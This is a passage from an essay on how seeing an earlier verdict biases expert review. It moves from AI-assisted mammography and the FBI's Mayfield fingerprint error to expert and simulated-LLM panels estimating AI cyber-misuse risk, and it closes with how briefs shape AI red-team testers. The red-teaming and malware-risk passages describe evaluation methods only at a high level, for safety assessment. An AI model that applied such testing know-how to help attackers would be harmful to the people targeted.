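An AI's marks can also direct a reader's attention. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists were more accurate with AI support, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Searching this way is efficient when the marks are in the right places, but it could hide whatever the system left unmarked, much as the shortened fault trees hid the missing branches.

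Good advice can outweigh these errors. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of 105,934 women in which sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with ordinary double reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to Business Standard's *Can AI catch breast cancer earlier?* (2026), the AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and higher-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them. The trial compared this whole arrangement with double reading without AI, so it can't show whether the radiologists would have done even better if they had judged the scans before seeing the highlights.

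A smaller experiment did vary whether readers saw the AI's rating before or after making their own judgement. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When readers saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they made their own judgement first, they changed a correct answer to match the wrong advice in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

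Judging first therefore did little to protect the readers' final answers. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because some readers who saw the AI's rating first might have made the same mistake without it. Adding a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, but the heatmaps came in the last round, when the readers had more practice.

This is a reason for a safety team using "commit, then reveal" to keep each expert's first answer, since the final answer may be no more independent than that of an expert who saw the team's verdict at the start. Asking experts why they changed their minds would also help. When the radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* revised a rating after seeing an AI's output, some said it showed a finding they had overlooked, and others said they trusted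 the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they usually cited trust in the AI.

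## Forensic laboratories: checking an identification without knowing the first answer

Forensic laboratories also ask one specialist to check another's answer. Some go further than the radiologists by using a procedure that records the first judgement before anything can change it. The evidence comes from police laboratories and psychology experiments, and none of it concerns AI evaluation.

### The Mayfield case

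On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked for help through Interpol. On 19 March the FBI's laboratory announced that one of the prints belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Agents watched Mayfield around the clock, searched his home and office, and arrested him on 6 May. He spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police identified the print's real source, an Algerian named Ouhnane Daoud.

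The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (2006) reconstructed what went wrong in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features on the print from the bag, mostly places where a ridge of skin ends or splits. A computer then searched millions of stored prints and returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield's fourth on the list. Green compared the two prints side by side and eventually charted 15 features they seemed to share. A second examiner, John Massey, verified the match, and the head of the unit, Wieners, reviewed it and agreed.

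Ten of the 15 features matched because, by an extraordinary coincidence, Mayfield's finger and Daoud's had a similar arrangement of ridges. Searching a huge database is a good way to find such near misses. The other five features did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred spots on the print from the bag, and the Inspector General concluded that Green saw features there because Mayfield's print had them. The report calls this circular reasoning, in which the examiner uses the suspect's print to decide what the unclear print shows, then counts the resemblance as evidence against the suspect.

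Green's first seven marks are unusually direct evidence of this, because he made them before seeing Mayfield's print. Afterwards he changed five of them. Three splits became endings, one ending became a split, and another ending moved by one ridge. The changes made the print look more like Mayfield's, but his original reading of four of the five turned out to be correct. He told investigators that when comparing prints he routinely ignored how he had first marked them.

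### The people who agreed

The FBI convened a panel of outside fingerprint experts, who thought that knowing Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General, however, did not find enough evidence to say that the verification procedure had caused the error. Massey declined to be interviewed and had left no notes, but colleagues said he was thorough, and he did not depend on Green for assignments or promotion. Wieners admitted that his respect for the other two had biased his own review, but he was not acting as a formal verifier.

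One reason it gives seems weak to me as an argument about blinding.

Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert independent of the FBI, also agreed with the match. But he knew the FBI's answer, because the court had asked him to review its identification. He later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". Because Moses wasn't blinded, his agreement can't show what a blinded examiner would have concluded. A blinded examiner might well have been fooled too, since they would have seen the same ten similarities, which were real but misleading.

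The Spanish police also knew the FBI's answer, but on 13 April they reported that their own comparison was negative. In the copying model, dissent from someone who has seen the first answer deserves full weight. Two days later the FBI's examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident", without having found out why the Spanish disagreed.

By then the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. They knew neither fact when they made the match, so these facts can't explain the original error. The Inspector General thought that learning them probably contributed to the examiners' failure to reconsider. Wieners conceded that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements.

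### Experiments with misleading context

Soon after the Mayfield error, researchers gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier in real casework, but said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. Four of the five changed their decision, with three now saying the prints did not match and one unable to decide. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, cite this as evidence that knowing about an earlier error can sway an examiner.

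In a follow-up, examiners again judged prints from their own past cases, this time after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports that they changed 17% of their earlier judgements. That was four changes in 24 judgements, and only six examiners took part.

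Some of those judgements might have changed anyway. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, examiners wrongly ruled out 8.8% of the pairs of prints that came from the same finger. When retested months later, without any misleading story, they did not repeat about 70% of these errors. A study with four changed judgements can't confidently separate the effect of a story from this kind of inconsistency.

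The best-known DNA experiment began with a real rape case in which one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and testified against the others. Two analysts who knew about the case had concluded that one of the accused could not be excluded as a contributor to a mixed DNA sample. Researchers later gave the same data to 17 analysts without telling them about the case. Twelve excluded the man, four called the evidence inconclusive, and only one agreed with the original analysts. Knowledge of the case may not fully explain the difference, because analysts were not randomly assigned to the two conditions and the original pair may have differed from the 17 in training or laboratory rules. Nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the mixture.

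Later work makes it unlikely that the effect is an accident of small samples. Curley and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, showing that expectations influence examiners. Stewart and Kukucka note that context matters most when the evidence is unclear, such as a smudged print or a distorted bite mark. We therefore can't infer much from the experiments about how often context changes the outcome of ordinary cases, many of which may be easy. Examiners do often receive context. Dror (2025) reports in *Biased and Biasing* that fingerprint experts learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

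Context can also change an impression without changing the decision. Stewart and Kukucka had 149 online volunteers compare a robber's face with three candidates, each with a randomly assigned confidence score that supposedly came from face recognition software. On a similarity scale from 1 to 7, volunteers rated the face with the highest score 4.21 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.20. But they picked candidates as the robber about equally often whatever their confidence score. The volunteers were not trained examiners, and most did badly on an attention check.

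### Blind and non-blind checks of firearms evidence

Verifiers in forensic laboratories rarely disagree with the first examiner. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, 72.4% of examiners said that a verifier "rarely" disagreed with their conclusions, and another 22.4% said "never". Wieners told the Inspector General that he had not had to resolve a single such dispute since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. Either the first examiners were almost always right or the checks were too weak to catch many of their mistakes.

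A European field study published in 2020 compared blind and non-blind checks of real casework in which examiners judged whether bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. According to the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services' summary, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the first examiners' conclusions when they were blind and 12.5% when they were not. The odds of disagreement were about five times as high in blind checks, a far wider gap than the one between blinded and informed readers in breast screening.

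Under the copying model, non-blind examiners behaved as if they copied the first conclusion about 70% of the time and otherwise judged for themselves. This estimate assumes that the blind and non-blind cases were equally difficult, which may not be true in a field study. It also counts all the missing disagreement as copying, although the first examiner's notes may have helped some non-blind examiners notice a real feature they would otherwise have missed.

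Higher-status examiners also had about 2.5 times the odds of having their own conclusion become final. Scurich and Albright (2026) add in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that the difference between blind and non-blind checks was larger when the first examiner outranked the second.

The study can't show that blind checking made the final conclusions more accurate, because nobody knew which guns had fired the bullets. The examiners were also judging the strength of the evidence, so two examiners could disagree without one saying "match" and the other "no match". Scurich and Albright describe the study as the only empirical one of verification in firearms work, and a single study is weak support for their view that laboratories should abandon non-blind verification.

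Non-blind checks have let errors through in cases where the right answer is known. In a 2023 proficiency test, examiners compared a bullet with three others that had come from a different gun of the same general type, and about 19% of their answers were false matches. One examiner who made this mistake reported that a colleague, who knew the conclusion, had agreed with it without further discussion. In a Rhode Island case, three examiners matched cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun, and Scientific American reports that non-blind verification compounded the error. These cases don't show that a blind check would have caught the errors.

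*Repeatability and Reproducibility* estimates that if a second examiner had independently checked the fingerprint pairs that the first had wrongly ruled out, the two would have disagreed on 81% of them, presumably leading to a review. The second examiner would have made the same mistake on the other 19%. Part of the benefit arises because a few weak examiners make a large share of the errors, so a randomly chosen colleague is likely to be better. These figures are for missed matches, whereas the Mayfield error was a false match.

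A request can reveal the first conclusion even when the conclusion itself is hidden. Some participants in the 2023 test assumed there had to be a match somewhere. In real cases, according to Scurich and Albright, submission forms may say "Please match these bullets to this gun". After the Mayfield case, the FBI planned to include non-matching decoys in its blind verifications. Without decoys, a verifier who received only declared matches could infer the first examiner's answer just from receiving the file.

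*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how managers at Houston's forensic laboratory select some firearms cases and hide the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second. A manager documents both conclusions before the two examiners discuss them. If a senior examiner then talks a junior one out of an objection, the record still shows that they first disagreed.

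### Linear sequential unmasking

Blind verification protects the second examiner from the first, but it would not have protected Green from Mayfield's print. An examiner has to see the suspect's print at some point, because the job is to compare it with the one from the scene. Linear sequential unmasking therefore controls when the examiner sees each piece of information:

1. The examiner studies the evidence from the scene alone, without any material from a suspect.
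2. The examiner records which features are visible.
3. The laboratory supplies the suspect's print or other reference material, and the examiner makes the comparison.
4. Any other information the examiner needs follows in a set order, and the examiner logs every change to the original analysis.

The examiner may still change the analysis, and sometimes should, because a clear print can help the examiner notice a real detail in a poor one. But the log records what changed and what the examiner had just seen. In the Mayfield case, it would have shown that Green revised five of his seven marks after looking at the suspect's print. The FBI had no rule requiring such a record. The Inspector General recommended one, and judged that Green would probably have avoided the error if he had firmly established and documented the clear features first. The ten real similarities would have remained, but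 the Inspector General considered them too unclear to support an identification.

An expanded version extends the idea to experts who work from several documents or kinds of evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, explain its three criteria for the order:

- **Biasing power:** how strongly the information might push the expert towards an answer. The least biasing comes first.
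- **Objectivity:** how little the information depends on someone's interpretation. The most objective comes first.
- **Relevance:** how much the information bears on the expert's question. The most relevant comes first.

A forensic pathologist, for example, would examine a body before reading the person's medical history. The criteria agree in that case, but they can also conflict. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a young child's statement in a fictional abuse case. The file contained a video of the police interview, a word-for-word transcript, and the suspect's written statement.

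The video is the original record, so it is highly relevant and more objective than anything derived from it. It also shows the child's distress, which could sway the expert whether or not the statement is accurate. Of the 52 psychologists, 24 would start with the transcript, 18 with the video and three with the suspect's statement. The others had no fixed order or said it would depend on the case. Otgaar and colleagues favour starting with the video, and cite research in which a child's sadness affected people's judgements just as strongly when they read a transcript. If that holds here, starting with the transcript would lose information without removing the bias.

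### Relevant to the case, irrelevant to the task

Ordering helps with information that an expert needs, but information the expert doesn't need can stay out of the file. Telling the two apart requires a test. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, adopted one in December 2015, in a document cited in *Circular Reasoning and Task-Irrelevant Information In The Mayfield Case* (Halkides, 2023). Roughly, information is task-relevant if a competent examiner needs it to draw a conclusion from the physical evidence by an accepted method.

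A confession fails this test, although it may be very relevant to the case. It raises the probability that the suspect left the print, but it contains no information about the ridges. Knowing that the print came from a crumpled plastic bag passes, because the surface affects how a print is distorted.

It is harder to decide what to withhold from a pathologist examining a child's death. Dror describes a pathologist who has found that deaths in the care of a mother's boyfriend turn out to be homicides more often than deaths in the care of a relative. The pattern could be real, and a pathologist deciding between homicide and accident might reasonably want to know who was there. But the pattern consists of earlier pathologists' decisions. If those pathologists were quicker to suspect boyfriends, the pattern began as a bias, and each new decision based on it would strengthen it.

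### Does context make decisions more accurate?

Some forensic scientists object that an examiner with more context makes better decisions. They have a point, because a true hint does help. Curley and colleagues showed 195 online volunteers short clips resembling security footage and asked whether a face matched the person in each. When the face did match, being told so made the volunteers more accurate, more confident and faster.

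*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) describes a reply by Bill Thompson, who modelled how forensic decisions affect verdicts. In his model, irrelevant context can lower the amount of similarity an examiner requires before declaring a match. Even a small drop can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why both sides have reasonable arguments. Suppose every pair of prints gets a similarity score. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 0 for prints from different people and 3 for prints from the same finger. Suppose also that the suspects have confessed and that 90% of them left the print.

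| Score needed for a match | Same-finger pairs called a match | Different-finger pairs called a match | All decisions that are correct | A match multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% | 72% | 111 |
| 2.0 | 84% | 2.3% | 85% | 37 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 6.7% | 93% | 14 |

An examiner who hears about the confessions and lowers the threshold from 2.5 to 1.5 gets far more decisions right. But an innocent suspect becomes about 11 times as likely to be falsely matched, and a reported match becomes much weaker evidence.

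The court will usually hear about the confession too. It starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the suspect left the print. If it believes the examiner used the strict threshold, a match raises those odds to about 1,000 to 1. If the examiner actually used the loose threshold, the odds should be only about 126 to 1. A court that makes this mistake counts the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner.

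So the objection holds for an examiner who makes the final decision alone, but not for one whose answer somebody else will combine with the same context. Thompson's reply also applies only to context that moves the threshold. Information about the surface or how a technician developed the print can help an examiner distinguish real features from distortion. In the simplified model, that would move the two sets of scores further apart, so the examiner could identify more true matches and make fewer false ones.

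## Panels that estimate AI risk: independent of each other, given the team's frame

There is little evidence besides expert opinion on how often criminals would succeed with an AI model's help, whereas a fingerprint examiner has a print to examine. Several groups have run expert panels on such questions since 2025, so most of the evidence in this section comes from AI risk assessment itself. The organisers take care to stop experts from copying each other, but they give every expert the same frame, which may be a starting estimate, a list of risks or a set of scenarios.

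### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) explain in *Scalable Delphi*, experts read briefing materials and then each give an estimate and written reasons without consulting the others. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, which includes the reasoning behind unusual answers, and the experts revise their estimates. The rounds continue until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three or four months.

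Most of the AI panels here use Delphi or a variant called IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the material and makes a private estimate.
2. The experts see each other's estimates and discuss them.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The experts don't have to reach a consensus. The discussion is there to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test people's reasoning.

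The private first round is a form of "commit, then reveal", but it only keeps the experts from seeing each other's estimates. If the organisers' briefing pushes every estimate up by ten percentage points, averaging a hundred estimates will not remove that error.

### A two-hour pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, tried IDEA on one step of a cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company, installs malware on its systems, and steals data or money. The experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed in creating the malware, assuming the phishing had worked and the group had full access to an AI model.

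The organisers specified the model's capability using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle has a "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed. The experts saw five puzzles in order of difficulty and assumed, for each one, that it was the hardest the model could reliably solve. The organisers also told them that the criminals' chance of success without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

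The two-hour workshop took place online, with the experts in two groups. They spent 15 minutes on each puzzle: 7.5 reading about it and making a private estimate, 5 discussing it and 2.5 revising their estimates.

The organisers invited twenty experts. Eleven accepted, two of them could not attend, and two more left after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question, but the organisers excluded the answers of two who had misread the questions. The estimates for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from five people. One workshop participant was also a co-author of the paper, so the panel was not entirely separate from the team.

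Overall, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of that time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole benchmark. The second range involves some extrapolation, since four Cybench puzzles have longer solve times than the hardest one the experts saw. It also hides a split between the groups, which is clear from the averages of their final answers:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
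|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real malware development, which involves many connected problems at once.

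Murray and colleagues report that each group converged on its own rationale in discussion. The private estimates did little to prevent this after the first puzzle, because the experts had already heard each other's views. One member of Group B wrote next to their first estimate for the last puzzle that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on how well it represented a real network. The five experts may therefore amount to closer to two independent opinions than five. But the groups had only three and two members, so they could also have differed by chance.

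Discussion can also correct mistakes. For the easiest puzzle, one member of Group B privately answered 75%, then changed it to 30% after hearing the others. The expert may have misunderstood the question until the discussion cleared it up, or may have given in to colleagues who had answered 25% and 25.5%. The expert recorded no reason for either answer.

### What the 25% baseline did

The baseline made the answers comparable. Without it, two experts might both say 40%, one because criminals are already good at writing malware and the other because the model helps a great deal. When everyone starts from 25%, the difference between an expert's answer and 25% is that expert's estimate of the model's contribution.

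It may also have anchored the experts. Six of the seven private answers for the easiest puzzle were between 25% and 35%, and one expert's private answer for the second puzzle was 25.1%, which that expert must have reached by starting from 25%. But the question more or less required the experts to start there, and an easy puzzle should produce an answer close to the baseline anyway.

The design can't separate these explanations, because every expert saw the same baseline and none gave their own first. The organisers could have given half the experts a baseline of 15% and the other half 35%, or asked each expert for a baseline before revealing the forecasters' figure. Either would have been difficult with so few people.

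A wrong baseline would make estimates wrong even if it didn't bias the experts' judgment. Suppose an expert correctly judges that the model doubles the odds of success. Given a baseline of 25%, the expert will answer 40%. But the answer should have been 18% if the true baseline is 10%, or 67% if the true baseline is 50%. A team could avoid this by asking experts how much the model multiplies the odds and keeping the baseline separate. The team could then correct the baseline later without repeating the elicitation.

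The order of the puzzles was also part of the frame. Some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because they knew the puzzles were getting harder.

### Estimating a value and approving one

SaferAI published a much larger study in December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a successful attempt.

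Nine outside experts estimated how AI would change the ten factors in a model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. They worked alone, discussed their answers in an online workshop and then made a second round of estimates. The organisers wanted estimates for each factor at five levels of AI capability, and they had approached 43 experts to find nine who would do it.

The team worked out the baseline values, which describe attacks without AI, from statistics, case studies and incident reports. One expert then reviewed each finished model and suggested corrections, which the team usually accepted.

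Approving a value is much easier than estimating one, and the team learns less from it. Suppose a reviewer thinks a step succeeds between 10% and 40% of the time. The reviewer might say 22% if asked for an estimate, but might well approve a value of 35% if shown it, because it isn't clearly wrong. The team would then know only that the reviewer finds 35% plausible.

Small errors of this kind can compound. If a model multiplies ten factors and each is 20% too high, the result is about six times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a pessimistic team may err in the same direction each time, and its reviewers may approve every value.

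Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may anchor on a finished baseline. They suggest that several experts could instead each build their own model and then work towards a consensus, although this would cost more.

SaferAI ran one small test of whether a reviewer would notice bad values. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, and the method resembles the decoys the FBI planned for its blind verifications. But a reviewer who noticed only 70% of such errors would catch all three about a third of the time. The test also involved only values already in the model, so it couldn't show whether the reviewer would notice a missing step.

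The nine experts who made their own estimates also had the team's baseline. One of them gave an estimate only a third of the baseline for that factor, although the question was about how much AI would help attackers. Murray and colleagues think this expert may have ignored the baseline. The expert may instead have thought it was far too high. If so, others may have had similar doubts but politely worked from the team's number. Asking each expert for their own baseline first would have revealed such doubts.

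### A fixed list of 24 risks

The largest of these panels considered AI risks in general. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run from September to November 2025. The experts rated 24 risks from an existing classification, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. A member of the core research team had led the work on that classification.

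For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments added no further safeguards. Assuming practical and cost-effective safeguards, it remained above 10% for five risks.

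A fixed list makes such a study possible because every expert rates the same risks using the same definitions. The organisers can then rank the risks and compare hundreds of answers. If each expert had written a separate list, someone would first have had to decide which items on the 272 lists meant the same thing.

But experts' ratings of 24 risks can't show whether the list is missing one. The size of the panel doesn't help, since all 272 experts worked from the same list and the omission effect could have influenced all of them.

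How a list groups risks can also affect the results. One category, weapons and cyberattacks, covers both state programmes for autonomous weapons and individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. When the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, 26.8% included this category, more than any other. If the classification had split it in two, perhaps neither half would have come first. Saeri and colleagues accept that their categories hide such differences, but say that finer ones would have been too demanding for the experts.

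The ratings for AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could be harmed, show how a frame can distort an answer. AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but the harm scale covered only harms to people, property, institutions and the environment. The organisers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and the ratings were low partly because of their confusion. The organisers discovered the problem because they had asked for written reasons, and they left AI welfare out of the main charts.

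The five-level scale may also have influenced the headline numbers. An expert who began by giving each level an equal share, the tendency Fox and Clemen described, would start with 20% on "catastrophic". The highest average in the study was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. This similarity doesn't show that the format produced the result, because experts clearly distinguished between risks and may well believe these figures. But a scale with seven levels, or with two levels above the catastrophic threshold, might have produced different figures. Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the 10% line.

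In the second and third rounds, experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, along with the anonymous reasons for them. The survey filled in each expert's own earlier answers, which saved time but meant that an expert who did nothing kept the old answer. A rating that stayed the same across three rounds may therefore reflect conviction or fatigue. The first-round ratings are the best record of what the experts thought before they saw each other's answers.

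### Three scenarios for 2030

Another survey led to a dispute over options that its organisers had left out. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In one question, it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match for reality.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Yarrow, 2025) objected that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. The survey included no scenario in which progress stalled, and Yarrow argued that the three options could anchor the panel by suggesting that anything slower was unrealistic.

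One of the report's authors replied that a panellist who expected less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. The author said that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. AI progress since then has made that scenario look less ambitious, but the argument about missing options doesn't depend on how the forecasts turn out.

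Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, pointed out that the experts on average expected only 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario, so they apparently didn't see it as an unreasonably high minimum. Yarrow replied that nobody can detect the effect of a question's wording from a single version of it. I think Yarrow is right, because if the average had been 95%, someone could equally have said that the experts had seen through the framing.

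Other surveys show how large such effects can be. In one that Yarrow cites, AI researchers saw a 50% chance of AI taking over all human work by 2047 when the question mentioned "tasks", and by 2116 when it mentioned "occupations". In another, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

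The institute did change its report in response to a related criticism. It had presented the panel shares that experts forecast as probabilities, although an expert who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who only leans that way would both answer 30%. By 2 December 2025 the report described the figures as shares of the panel, but it kept the same three scenarios. The author who replied also said that the institute was testing the effects of framing within the panel and would publish more about them.

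### Panels of simulated experts

Experts who know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are scarce and expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on AI risk modelling therefore discussed using language models to replace or supplement them. The participants thought the models should follow a structured process such as Delphi. In a simulated panel, a language model receives a description of an expert, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and answers in that role.

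SaferAI has already relied on such panels. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of its nine attack models, and five simulated experts, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated it for the other eight. One human expert then checked the simulated experts' numbers for implausible values, again approving estimates rather than making them.

Murray and colleagues could compare the two panels on the ransomware model, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Their estimates also varied less between experts and gave a much smaller increase in total risk from AI.

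Lorenz and Fritz repeated both SaferAI exercises with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the pilot's task, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 percentage points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. GPT-5.1 was therefore a long way from Group B, and its agreement with Group A doesn't show which group is right. In SaferAI's own earlier tests, simulated experts had been closer to the more cautious humans.

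In the ransomware exercise, the models again matched the human experts well on probabilities, but not always on quantities. These are the median final estimates for the most capable AI:

| Quantity | Baseline everyone received | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

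Lorenz and Fritz found that models and humans agreed most when their answers stayed near a known baseline. The baseline may explain part of that agreement, because two panels that start from 25% and add a little will end up close together whether or not 25% was a good starting point.

A misunderstanding in the same exercise shows how a shared starting point can mislead most of a panel. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average ransom among those who pay is $550,000. The experts had to estimate the size of a ransom when a victim pays. On both models, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, while the human experts started from the correct figure of $550,000.

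The Delphi feedback then made one panel worse. Only one simulated expert on Claude Opus 4.1 had read the question correctly. It first answered $575,000, but after learning that the average was $254,000, it lowered its estimate to $275,000 because its first answer was an outlier. Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and explained that the others had probably mixed up two quantities. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

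When one model plays five experts, their estimates are not independent. In the first round, different roles on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the experts saw the feedback, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. A team that wants independent answers would therefore do better to use several models from different developers than to add more roles to one, though even different models share many errors.

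### Whether a language model can be blinded

A human expert who hasn't seen the team's report doesn't know what is in it, but a language model may have been trained on the report and on articles and forum posts that discussed it. Nobody can make the model temporarily forget this material.

GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024 and Claude Opus 4.1's in January 2025, before SaferAI published either study, so the models could not have learned the human experts' answers from the published papers. Newer models may well have been trained on both papers, so repeating the comparison with them would be a weaker test.

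Lorenz and Fritz also looked for memorised answers in a different task, in which the models predicted AI agents' scores on Cybench. Some of those scores were old enough to be in the training data. When the models had to recall the scores with no other information, their average errors were 18.9 and 13.4 percentage points. When they were given the other agents' scores and descriptions, the errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9, so recall alone can't explain their accuracy. The models also did nearly as well on agents whose results had appeared after the models' training data ended.

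These checks can detect a memorised number, but they can't detect the shared background problem. A model that has read years of writing by the same small group of risk researchers may have absorbed their opinions and assumptions without having seen any particular estimate.

Even a name can draw on information from a model's training. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both the agents and the benchmark, the predictions for Cybench had a correlation of −0.22 with the real scores. With the names and descriptions included, the correlation was 0.97, and most of the improvement came from identifying the agents. Knowing which agent is being tested is useful for the task, but it also brings in whatever the model has read about that agent's reputation. A safety team that names its own system in the question may unintentionally bring in that reputation when it consults a simulated expert.

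An unpublished verdict is easier to withhold from simulated experts, because a team can leave it out of the prompt and start each one with no memory of earlier conversations. The team can also question the same simulated expert with and without its baseline, which is impossible with a person who has already seen the number. Lorenz and Fritz varied the evidence and the wording, but did not remove the baseline from SaferAI's questions. Removing it would be an inexpensive way to measure how much the 25% baseline shifts a language model's estimates, although it could not show how much the baseline shifted those of the people in the pilot.

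## AI red-team studies: what the testers are told

Red teamers have access to an AI system and can try to make it cause harm, whereas a panel has to guess how it might. The testers' instructions, or brief, can reveal a little or a lot of what the safety team already believes. Most of the evidence in this section comes from AI evaluation, with some official guidance from computer security. None of it compares similar testers who were given different briefs for the same system, so nobody can yet measure how much is lost by briefing them.

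### Open, directed and fully informed briefs

Under an open brief, testers look for anything harmful. Under a directed brief, they try to produce a specified harm, for example by getting an agent to leak customer records. Under a fully informed brief, the team also tells them what it has found so far and which safeguards it has added.

Testers with an open brief count as blinded experts if they haven't seen the team's list. Testers with a directed brief are told one item on that list, and fully informed testers count as informed experts.

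Many briefs specify part of the task and leave the rest to the tester. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, describes two kinds of expert red teaming. In scenario-based probing, testers check whether a model can help with specific steps of, for example, a particular crime. In goal-based probing, they start from a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far the model can get. Goal-based testers choose their own approach, but the institute still picks the goal, so they may miss unrelated problems such as dangerous medical advice.

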